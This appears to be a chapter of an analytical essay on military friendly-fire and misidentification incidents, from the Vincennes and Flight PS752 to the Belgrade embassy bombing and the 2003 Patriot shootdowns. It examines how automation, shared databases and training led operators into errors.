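The captain of the Sides judged the same aircraft harmless, and some of the crew took it for an airliner. The comparison is rough, because the Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was going to pass to one side of her. It shows that a crew could reach the right answer from the available data, but not whether stress or design kept the Vincennes crew from doing so. Even on the Sides, two men remembered telling their tactical officer that the aircraft was a civil flight, and he did not remember hearing them.

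Staffing also contributed, though neither side of the argument gives it much weight. Rogers had moved his best air defence officer to the seat beside him and put an inexperienced one in charge of the air defence team. The officer beside him also had to relay reports to the task force by radio. Fogarty found that the coordinator had stepped in because he thought his new team leader was weak. The staffing change removed a check between the man shouting altitudes and the captain.

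The false details persisted after the engagement. At 10:49 the Vincennes reported that it had destroyed an F-14. That evening its detailed report repeated the errors about the military code, the descent and the altitude of 7,800 feet. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe then told the press the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor. Only the tapes corrected these errors. If the crew's memories had been the only evidence, the descent might well have become the accepted version.

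Iran never accepted that the shooting was a mistake without legal consequences. It asked ICAO's governing council to condemn the United States and recognise the shooting as an international crime. The council instead deplored the airliner's accidental destruction through "errors in identification", according to ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992). Fogarty wrote that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly low over a battle.

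### A radar facing the wrong way

In the early hours of 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Its air defence crews then waited for cruise missiles in reply. The authorities nevertheless kept Tehran's airspace open, and Flight 752 took off from Imam Khomeini airport at 06:12, about an hour late.

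The Iranian Revolutionary Guard unit that shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 operated a Tor-M1, a vehicle-mounted short-range missile system with its own radar. In its final report of March 2021, Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board blamed the crew's failure to realign the radar after moving the vehicle, which left it with an error of 107 degrees.

A radar of this kind measures a target's direction relative to the vehicle. To turn that into a compass bearing, the system must know which way the vehicle faces, and a wrong setting rotates the whole picture. In this case

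$$\text{displayed bearing} = \text{true bearing} + \text{error} = 143^\circ + 107^\circ = 250^\circ$$

The airliner was south-east of the unit but appeared to be west-south-west of it. The readings for its distance, speed and altitude would all have been correct. But an aircraft 10 kilometres away would have appeared about 16 kilometres from its true position, and one that had just left the airport would have looked as if it were flying in from the south-west.

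According to the Iranian board, the operator tried to report the target to his command post, but the message did not get through. The rules required approval to fire, but he fired without it less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, and launched a second missile about half a minute later. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard's aerospace force, said a few days after the crash that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

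Some of the correct data should have made the operator doubt this. Cruise missiles usually fly low, while Flight 752 was more than 4,000 feet above the ground and climbing. Several other airliners had left the same airport that morning, and if the radar was on at the time, they should have appeared in the wrong place too.

A forensic team appointed by the Canadian government published its own analysis in June 2021, because many of the dead were Canadian citizens or residents. It found no evidence that the shooting was premeditated and agreed that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target.

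The two inquiries disagreed about responsibility. The Iranian board described an error that the authorities had not foreseen when they decided flights could safely continue. The Canadians held Iran's senior civilian and military leaders responsible for keeping the airspace open during an alert and for deploying a missile unit with poor alignment, training and communications. Their criticism is persuasive because a lost radio link and a misaligned radar are ordinary faults that a commander should plan for.

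The Canadian team complained that Iran had offered little evidence for its account and had not properly explained how the misalignment arose or why nobody noticed it. Iran appears not to have released recordings comparable to the Vincennes tapes, so the 107-degree figure rests largely on the word of the armed forces that fired the missiles. Some relatives of the dead suspect that the shooting was deliberate. The Association of Families of Flight PS752 Victims (2023) set up a fact-finding committee made up entirely of relatives, who spent more than 20 months investigating with military and aviation experts.

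### Checks for misread data and for wrong data

If Iran's account is right, the two crews needed opposite advice. Another look at a console would have shown the Vincennes crew that the airliner was not descending. In Tehran, another look at the radar would have shown the same wrong bearing, so the operator needed evidence from another source, such as the airport's controllers. Training crews to trust the display over their colleagues would have helped on the Vincennes but not in Tehran, while training against automation bias would have helped mainly in Tehran.

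*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines both shootdowns as part of a wider argument that automation has reduced air defence operators from active control to passive supervision. That describes the Patriot crews of 2003 better than these two crews, whom it fits poorly because they identified the aircraft themselves. But the paper also lists what an operator needs for real control, including a working knowledge of the system's weaknesses and the ability to question its output. The identification operator on the Vincennes evidently did not realise that his IFF readout still came from the airfield. The Tor operator had no link to his command post, so he had little to check his radar against.

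A second person's approval is the usual remedy for both kinds of error, and the Vincennes obtained it before firing. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander, agreed to the engagement on condition that the ship first warn the aircraft. But he had no usable live data from the Vincennes and could not check what its crew told him, so his approval added little protection against their mistakes.

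The Iranian rule was better designed for such conditions, because an operator who heard nothing from the command post was not allowed to fire. It depended only on the operator's willingness to hold his fire, even if nobody had accurate data. The Vincennes crew, by contrast, took the airliner's silence as a sign of hostility.

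## Why did American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade?

In the spring of 1999 NATO was bombing Yugoslavia to stop its government's repression of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Around midnight on 7 May an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in New Belgrade, killing three journalists, Shao Yunhuan, Xu Xinghu and Zhu Ying, and injuring about 20 other people. The planners believed the building was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement (FDSP), a Yugoslav agency that bought military equipment. They had about three weeks to check the target and were not under fire.

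The American government gave its explanation twice in the summer of 1999. Pickering, President Clinton's envoy, presented it to the Chinese government in June (*Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, 1999). Tenet, the director of the CIA, presented it to Congress in July (*DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999).

### From a street address to coordinates

The CIA began to consider the FDSP as a target in March, when the military command was looking for more targets. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, had demanded 2,000, according to Artificial Bureaucracy. The CIA usually advised on which kinds of target mattered and left the coordinates to others. The FDSP package was the only one the agency put together entirely by itself during the war, and it had no written procedure for doing so.

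The agency knew the street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates. In mid-April an intelligence officer in Washington tried to find the address on two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and an American government map from 1997. None of them showed the FDSP.

The officer then used a method that soldiers learn for estimating positions in the field. Three buildings with known addresses, two hotels and a party headquarters, stood about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti and assumed the house numbers were the same at both ends of each line.

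That works only if parallel streets use the same numbering. If one street counts from its northern end and the next from its southern end, number 2 comes out at the wrong end of the street. Pickering told the Chinese that several of the officer's assumptions about the numbering were wrong. The lines led to a building on a small side street, about 300 metres from the real FDSP. (Artificial Bureaucracy puts the distance at 440 metres.)

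### An embassy at its old address

The embassy had moved to New Belgrade in 1996, but every American database that listed it still had it at the old site, some four miles away. American diplomats had visited the new building, and its address was in the phone book. An intelligence report from 1997 also gave the correct address, but nobody entered it in the databases. (An outdated record also lay behind the strike on the Minab school in 2026.)

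Tenet said that analysts built these databases to catalogue targets, so they paid little attention to foreign embassies. Updating records was dull work that managers often cut first. Nancy Pelosi, a member of the House intelligence committee, said that one agency had blamed the poor data on Yugoslavia's low priority. Tenet denied this, but he conceded that the database work might not have received the same attention as the rest of the work.

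Once the CIA had the coordinates, staff checked them against several databases for protected sites nearby. The searches found no embassy because the databases listed none at that location. Satellite pictures showed no flags or seals, but they also showed no sign that the building belonged to the FDSP. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, testified alongside Tenet that an office building in a city is much harder to identify than an oil refinery, which few other things resemble.

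The planners tried to limit the harm they could foresee. They noticed a sports facility near the target and scheduled the strike for midnight partly so that the facility would be empty.

Tenet called the databases the "critical linchpin" of the failure. Hamre placed the main fault earlier, in a target folder that did not explain how the analyst had located the building. Hamre's view is more convincing. A correct database entry would have saved the embassy, but only because embassies belong on a no-strike list. If the lines on the map had led to a block of flats, the strike would probably have gone ahead even with every embassy correctly located in the databases.

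### Reviews that repeated one another

The CIA considered the nomination at three meetings, but nobody there asked how the officer had found the building. The package then went to the Pentagon and to European Command, the American headquarters for the region, without a warning that the location was an estimate. Reviewers there treated the location as established. Pickering said that the Pentagon's review had found nothing new, but Hamre told Congress that the review that should have happened in Washington never did.

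The reviewers concentrated on whether the FDSP was a legitimate target, what its loss would do to the Yugoslav war effort and how to limit damage nearby. Hamre said the approval process did not normally include asking whether the coordinates were right.

European Command checked the coordinates only by comparing the target sheet with what analysts at the national mapping agency had put in the database. Tenet called this process circular. Both sets of figures came from the same estimate, so comparing them could reveal a typing mistake but not that the building was wrong.

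Jon Lindsay, who served as a Navy intelligence officer in the Kosovo war and later wrote *Information Technology and Military Power*, calls this circular reporting. As Artificial Bureaucracy recounts his argument, each review of the embassy target relied on the one before, so the supporting documents looked like separate confirmations but all repeated one mistake. Lindsay described the result in his journal at the time as "an immense error, perfectly packaged". By the end, the PowerPoint slide for the embassy looked as well vetted as the slides for hundreds of targets that NATO struck without incident.

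Pickering said the reviewers trusted the procedures because so many earlier locations had been correct. Hamre put the success rate at 99.9 per cent, or about one failure in the roughly 900 targets NATO attacked. A reviewer who had seen hundreds of accurate folders had little reason to suspect that the CIA had prepared this one differently.

### Three reviewers, one database

A calculation with invented figures shows how much protection is lost when reviewers share a source. Suppose a proposed target is an embassy, and three reviewers each check it against a record of protected sites. Any such record has a 10 per cent chance of giving the wrong location for the embassy. A reviewer with a correct record still has a 10 per cent chance of failing to notice that the target is a protected site.

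If each reviewer uses a separately compiled record, the chance that one of them misses the embassy is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$$

and the chance that all three miss it is

$$0.19^3 \approx 0.007$$

or 0.7 per cent. If they share one database, all three will miss the embassy whenever the database is wrong. They will also miss it if the database is right and all three are careless:

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1^3 \approx 0.101$$

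The chance of a complete miss is now about 10 per cent, or 15 times as high. Extra reviewers would hardly reduce it, because they protect only against carelessness. With ten people checking the same database, it would still be about 10 per cent.

The folder has three signatures whether the reviewers checked separate records or the same database, so a commander cannot tell which they did. Suppose that one proposed target in 100 is a protected building, and that reviewers never raise false alarms. Three clean checks lower the chance that the target is protected to about 1 in 14,000 if they used separate records, but only to about 1 in 1,000 if they used the same database.

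The databases listed the embassy at its old address, so no number of reviewers could have found its real location in them. Pickering admitted that the target database and the no-strike list "were not independently constructed", and the old address had been copied from one database to another. Anyone who had visited the embassy would have been an independent source. The CIA's Balkans analysts followed an online discussion of the target but did not take part. CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999) explains that they had no special knowledge that would have let them correct the mistake. Other CIA employees did know where the embassy was, but nobody consulted them.

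Tenet told Congress that, in future, people who knew the city must review and sign each target package. Hamre was more cautious. He said American forces were processing 2,000 strikes a night in the 1991 Gulf War, and that in a war of that size it would be much harder to have someone with local knowledge review every target.

### The officer who doubted the location

One CIA officer, whose job had nothing to do with targeting, heard about the nomination by chance and remembered reading some years earlier that the FDSP was a block away from the building in the package. On 4 May he phoned an officer at the American task force in Naples, told him about the discrepancy and said he was trying to resolve it. That evening he found information that supported his view, but he did not pass it on before leaving for a training course on 6 and 7 May. According to Tenet, he did not yet know that the building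 was on the strike list.

He returned to his office on the afternoon of 7 May and learned that the strike would take place that night. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to before. A second officer in Naples told him that the bomber was already on its way.

People remember the rest of that call differently. Tenet said the CIA officer tried to explain that the building might not be the FDSP headquarters. The officers in Europe thought he meant it was another FDSP building and so still a legitimate target. In Lindsay's version, someone asked the caller about collateral damage and he could not point to any. He could hardly have done so, since he doubted the building was the FDSP headquarters but did not know what it was.

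It was probably not too late to stop the attack. Hamre testified that the headquarters had the authority to call off a strike, and that officers had done so several times during the campaign when late information raised doubts. But they needed a reason, and this caller did not seem to be giving them one. A rule requiring someone to reconfirm the location after any challenge would have been more useful, because the caller could have triggered it without knowing what the building was.

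Neither the caller nor the officers he reached took the matter to senior commanders. A CIA board later reviewed the conduct of the agency's staff. According to CIA's *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), the board asked why one officer had not told his supervisor on 7 May about a conversation suggesting that they had targeted the wrong building. It also asked whether anyone had expressed doubt about the location while the CIA was preparing the package. If anyone had, the warning did not reach the military with the package.

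Representative Julian Dixon, the committee's senior Democrat, warned against overstating the importance of the phone calls. The officer was outside the targeting process and had come across the target nomination by accident, so even if the calls had stopped the strike, that would not have shown that the safeguards worked.

In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one employee and disciplined six others, and The Independent reported that Tenet had praised the officer who raised the doubts. *CIA-Embassy* (Swan, 2000) reports that the agency conceded that people at all levels shared the blame. In a lawsuit described in HeraldNet's *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*, one CIA officer's lawyers argued that the agency had falsely blamed him and other mid-level and junior staff.

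### Was the strike deliberate?

China did not accept that the bombing was an accident. Its representative told the Security Council that NATO had "flagrantly attacked" the embassy (United Nations, *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest Over Attack*, 1999). Clinton apologised to President Jiang Zemin and promised a thorough investigation. China disputed the American conclusion, according to *Shared Victimhood*, an article on Chinese newspaper coverage of the war. The United States later paid China $28 million in compensation and promised another $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead.

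That October, the London newspaper The Observer published the most detailed claim that the attack was deliberate. In *Nato bombed Chinese deliberately*, Sweeney, Holsoe and Vulliamy (1999) reported that NATO had detected the embassy transmitting signals for the Yugoslav army and had taken it off a list of prohibited targets. They cited senior military and intelligence sources and three other NATO officers, all unnamed. A later Observer article, summarised by the World Socialist Web Site (1999), quoted an American colonel who allegedly boasted of "great targeting" and said that two bombs had hit the defence attaché's office.

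Others found the CIA's role suspicious because the only target it nominated in the campaign turned out to be an embassy. *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*, by FAIR, a group that monitors the American press, adds that the nomination came from the CIA's counter-proliferation staff. This staff belonged to the agency's covert operations branch, and its analysts had named China as the leading exporter of goods and technology related to weapons of mass destruction. That might suggest a motive, but it is not evidence that anyone deliberately chose the embassy.

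Britain denied The Observer's story, and a foreign editor at The New York Times called it "not terribly well-sourced", according to In These Times. The New York Times then investigated the bombing and reported in April 2000 that it had found no evidence of a deliberate act. In These Times (2000) argued that the New York Times article still conveyed doubts about the official account. Steven Lee Myers, who wrote the New York Times article, later told the Columbia Journalism Review that no other journalist had been able to match The Observer's main claims. The Observer's reporters said in 2019 that they stood by their work.

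William Arkin, a military analyst and critic of NATO's bombing, also concluded that the strike was an accident. In Salon's *A "boneheaded" bombing* (2000), he blamed a CIA employee who had misread a map.

The official evidence also has weaknesses. Pickering's and Tenet's accounts match closely, but Hamre told Congress he was using the same evidence as Pickering, so their agreement adds little support. The House committee provided a better check by interviewing the CIA officer and the people he had phoned, and reading the original targeting documents. Its chairman, Porter Goss, concluded that nobody involved had believed the target was the embassy.

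The bombing was much more likely an accident than a deliberate attack. The faulty method explains why the planners chose that building, and the officer's doubts were about the same error that investigators later found. The accuracy of the bombs is not evidence either way, because they would have hit the same building whether or not the planners knew it was the embassy. Proof that the embassy had relayed army signals would matter only if it also showed that the planners knew this and acted on it.

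The no-strike list from that spring would be stronger evidence. If The Observer was right, there should be a record of someone removing the embassy from the list. If the American account is right, the list should still show the embassy on 7 May, at the address it had left three years earlier.

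## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down allied aircraft in 2003?

American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing all three men aboard. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that he mistook for an Iraqi one. The Patriot crews had about a minute or less to notice their mistake, compared with three weeks for the reviewers of the Belgrade target. Their screens showed an incoming missile, and the Army had trained them to trust what the system displayed.

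### Automatic and semi-automatic fire

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers watch the radar picture. Several batteries report to a battalion command centre. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the coalition deployed about 60 batteries in 2003 to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but their crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

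In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires at anything it classifies as a threat unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, argues that the automatic mode suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which works at lower altitudes, where there is far more traffic for the computer to misclassify.

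When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance to units was not to use the automatic mode. Units switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Soldiers reported close calls with friendly aircraft, but nobody shot one down, and the Army came to rely on the automatic mode.

### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the British loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait.

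American military accounts date the shootdown to 22 March, while FlightGlobal (2004) gives 23 March. Both dates fit the board's summary, which gives the time of impact as 23:48 on 22 March, or 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait. The three-hour difference implies that the first time is Greenwich Mean Time.

Patriot's computer used fixed rules to classify objects as missiles, based on how they flew and whether they answered an IFF query. The rules for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because the programmers had written them to cover missiles from all over the world. ZG710 matched these rules when it began its descent towards the base.

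The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when they saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no answer, and had about one minute to decide. The rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence, and they did. Their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and instantly killed both men aboard. The board found that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

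Early accounts blamed the dead airmen for not switching on their IFF. The board rejected this, because the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. Ground staff had also tested the equipment successfully before the flight. But there was no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any IFF query during the mission. The board thought a power failure was the most likely explanation, and some power failures did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The airmen could not follow the procedure for returning without IFF because they did not know that theirs had failed.

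The battery's own IFF system could send encrypted Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Having them would have made a difference only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1, and a power failure might have disabled both modes.

The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that an investigation by U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the Middle East, blamed the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board also found that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin 2004). The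 British account is more convincing because the failed transponder explains only why ZG710 did not identify itself, while Patriot's broad rules for classifying missiles explain why the system mistook it for one.

### The F-16 that fired on a radar

Two days after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery's radar. The jet's warning equipment had shown that a radar was targeting it, and the pilot assumed that the radar was Iraqi, according to a press article in the AI Incident Database. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of a 2004 news story.

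Few details of this incident are public. Fox News reported that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the F-16. The Defense Science Board's public summary describes the incident in one sentence and omits how Patriot classified the jet, what IFF returned and how long the pilot had to react. Neither account mentions anyone else approving the shot, so the pilot probably made the decision alone.

The pilot made a mistake similar to the Patriot crews'. He received a correct warning that a radar was pointing at him, but the warning did not identify whose radar it was, and he took it for an enemy's.

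### The F/A-18

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk from a mission over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts CENTCOM's finding that a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook his jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command centre, which recorded it as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected what it took to be a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery. Each report made the other units more confident that they were tracking a missile.

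*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes what the second battery saw. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion, had left the battery by then and relied on unnamed sources. They told him that the screen showed a missile's launch point in Iraq and its impact point on the battery itself, and that several batteries seemed to be tracking it. An operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the battery fired two interceptors before anyone did. White reported two white flashes in his night-vision equipment and tried to turn away, but the interceptors destroyed his plane in less than ten seconds.

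#### Who gave the order?

The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch, but Hawley gives a different account. After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted targets checked again before any shot, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April the command centre's tactical director told the battery to bring its launchers to ready, though according to Hawley he only wanted to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

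CENTCOM, as quoted in the NBC copy, said that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that the missiles then launched, which supports Hawley's account of the order. CENTCOM also found that soldiers had broken the procedure for reaching that status. The director's intent remains unclear, because CENTCOM also described a staff who believed they had to launch quickly.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this criticism relied on hindsight. CENTCOM eventually announced that it would not discipline anyone.

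#### What was the radar tracking?

CENTCOM concluded that the operators had misidentified the jet. In this account, the computer put a real object in the wrong category. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track, so the computer displayed an object that did not exist. The interceptor, a newer type with its own radar seeker, searched for the missile and found White's aircraft nearby instead.

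False tracks were certainly a problem. Riggs watched them appear on the battalion's screens in Kuwait before the invasion, and he reports that there were hundreds during the war. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested a mechanism (Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*). A radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to return:

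$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{speed of light} \times \text{time}}{2}$$

If two similar radars track the same aircraft, one may receive the echo of a pulse that the other sent and calculate the aircraft's distance using the wrong starting time. An error of 100 microseconds would put a ghost target 15 kilometres from the real one. This would fit Hawley's explanation, but it is a guess, as Postol says in his paper's title.

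The evidence may never settle the matter. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators had no recordings comparable to the Vincennes tapes. Neither Hawley nor The Washington Post gives an IFF result for White's jet. If the track was a ghost, there was no transponder at that position to reply.

White's wingman was also nearly shot down. His F/A-18 appeared as a missile on the screen of a third battery, about 100 miles to the south. According to Riggs's sources, the battery's officers had orders to launch but checked the flight data first and held fire.

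### Software, missing links and rules

The software failed differently in the two shootdowns. With the Tornado, the computer applied its rules as written, but the rules were too broad. Narrower rules, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, might have kept the Tornado from looking like a threat. They would not have helped White if the radar was displaying a ghost, because a ghost has whatever speed and course the interference produces.

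Missing communications equipment contributed to the loss of the Tornado. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board of inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely alone, not that the computer fired by itself. With more information about the air traffic, the crew would probably have recognised the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

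On 2 April the battalion's communications were working, and the mistake spread through them. Interference could have affected both radars, and the command centre passed the result back to the batteries as confirmation. The Belgrade reviewers had made a similar error when they compared copies of one estimate.

The Defense Science Board criticised the weak links between Patriot, radar aircraft and Navy ships, and the lack of any reliable way to match their tracks. That criticism is sound, but the F/A-18 case shows that a battery also needs the shared data to come from a different kind of sensor, or at least from one that the same fault cannot affect.

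The air route planners also contributed to the shootdown. One headquarters ran the airspace and another commanded the Patriot batteries. ZG710 followed the published height and speed for its return, but that procedure did not take the batteries' positions into account. The board thought the aircraft might otherwise have taken a different route.

The rules of engagement gave the Tornado little protection because they allowed a crew to fire at anything the computer classified as an anti-radiation missile. The change after that shootdown was meant to add a human decision, but that decision concerned the launchers' status rather than the target. As a result, an order that sounded like a precaution had the effect of an order to fire.

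After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from an Air Force controller. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get approval, so the rule protected pilots but largely removed the defence against missiles. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody found out whether the rule would have let any through.

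### Why the crews trusted the computer

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's laboratory studied the shootdowns for him.

Hawley found that automation had changed the operators' job, but the Army had not changed how it prepared them. Operators who run an engagement step by step know what is happening because they are doing it, while those who monitor a computer must stay alert for hours, then notice that something is wrong, work out what is happening and step in, all within the last few seconds. People are bad at this, and Hawley doubts that training can make them reliable.

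Poor training made the problem worse. After 1991 the Army shortened the training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews. Soldiers practised set drills until they qualified, and few exercises included computer errors. Hawley concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, regardless of the rules on human control.

Hawley has a stake in this account because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He recounts with some satisfaction that an investigator later told him the paper had predicted everything. But others reached similar conclusions. The British board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with too little practice in recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and it called for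 more human control.

In White's case, the battalion's soldiers knew about the false tracks, so blind trust describes it less well. Riggs saw an officer write daily reports about them, and once saw an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the crew not to shoot. The battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative but did not get one. The company's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise telling them from real ones.

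According to Riggs's sources, the track on 2 April looked unlike any false track the soldiers had seen. They may have fired because they thought they had learned to recognise false tracks. The next day the same battery's screen showed 15 missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the command centre and had the authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the system and did not fire.

A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the invasion. The Army admitted in an internal report, which Riggs describes, that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about them. White's father complained that nobody had warned the pilots either.

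Hawley credits the Army with accepting after the shootdowns that Patriot can be wrong. The Army added checks before firing and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But as of 2017 it had not lengthened training much, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Real threats were a tiny share of what Patriot's radars detected in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, compared with about 41,000 coalition sorties (individual aircraft flights).

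Patriot crews engaged nine of the missiles Iraq fired, which were the ones they needed to shoot at. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews let another six go because of where those missiles were expected to land.

Suppose that the system detects all nine and also mistakes a fraction $f$ of the friendly sorties for missiles. The share of its alarms that are real is

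$$\frac{9}{9 + 41{,}000 \times f}$$

The rates below are illustrative, not measurements of Patriot.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sortie in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96 per cent |
| 1 sortie in 10,000 | 4.1 | 69 per cent |
| 1 sortie in 1,000 | 41 | 18 per cent |

If the computer raises one false alarm per 1,000 friendly sorties, it handles 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly, but more than four in five of its alarms are false. An operator who is told only the 99.9 per cent figure will trust those alarms far too much.

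The two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. Patriot's real false-alarm rate must have been higher, because crews held fire on other false tracks. Each flight could also pass within view of several batteries. If all 60 batteries had seen every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for a mistake, and an error rate of one in a million would still have produced two or three mistakes. The 2.5 million figure is an upper limit, but the Defense Science Board also put the number of possible sightings in the millions.

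Even when an alarm was probably false, firing could be a reasonable choice if the crew had no time to learn more. Suppose that an alarm has an 18 per cent chance of being real, and that a real missile would kill 100 people. Ignoring the alarm would lead to 18 deaths on average. If every false alarm were a two-seat aircraft, firing would lead to an average of 1.6 deaths (82 per cent of two). Patriot crews also expected chemical warheads, which strengthened the case for firing.

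The arithmetic does show the value of a quick check. If checking the object's speed exposed nine in ten false alarms, their number would fall from 41 to about four, and the share of alarms that were real would rise from 18 to 69 per cent. The officers who spared White's wingman made this kind of check.

The case for firing at the Tornado was weaker, because that alarm was for an anti-radiation missile. In April 2003 a CENTCOM spokeswoman said Iraq had launched two types of ballistic missile, some rockets and one cruise missile at coalition forces and Kuwait. If her list was complete, Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, and every alarm for one was false. The crew could not have known that at the time, but the list supports the board's view that the rules should have reflected the weapons Iraq actually had.

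### The Red Sea, December 2024

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Gettysburg fired at a second F/A-18F about a minute later, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. Task & Purpose reports that the ship also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

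The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had attacked the carrier's group with drones and cruise missiles that night, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for more cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment and the data link that shares aircraft positions had both failed repeatedly during the deployment. The sailors on duty did not know that IFF was down. The ship had also restricted its main radar while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having problems too.

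These faults left the crew with poor information, but investigators still held the captain responsible and judged his decision "neither responsible nor prudent" given everything available to him. Sailors ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and its crew had not taken part in planning that day's air strikes.

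U.S. Fleet Forces Command's announcement, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasizes human failings, listing too little joint training, a team that did not challenge the captain enough, and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention the equipment. But Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system the Vincennes also carried.

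As in the Tornado shootdown, the IFF had failed without the knowledge of the people relying on it, and the crew had poor awareness of the friendly aircraft around them. These accounts do not show that the computer classified the jets as missiles or fired without an order, so the case is not evidence of the automatic-fire problem that Hawley describes.

### Kuwait, March 2026

On the night of 1–2 March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the losses as friendly fire, based on CENTCOM's statements.

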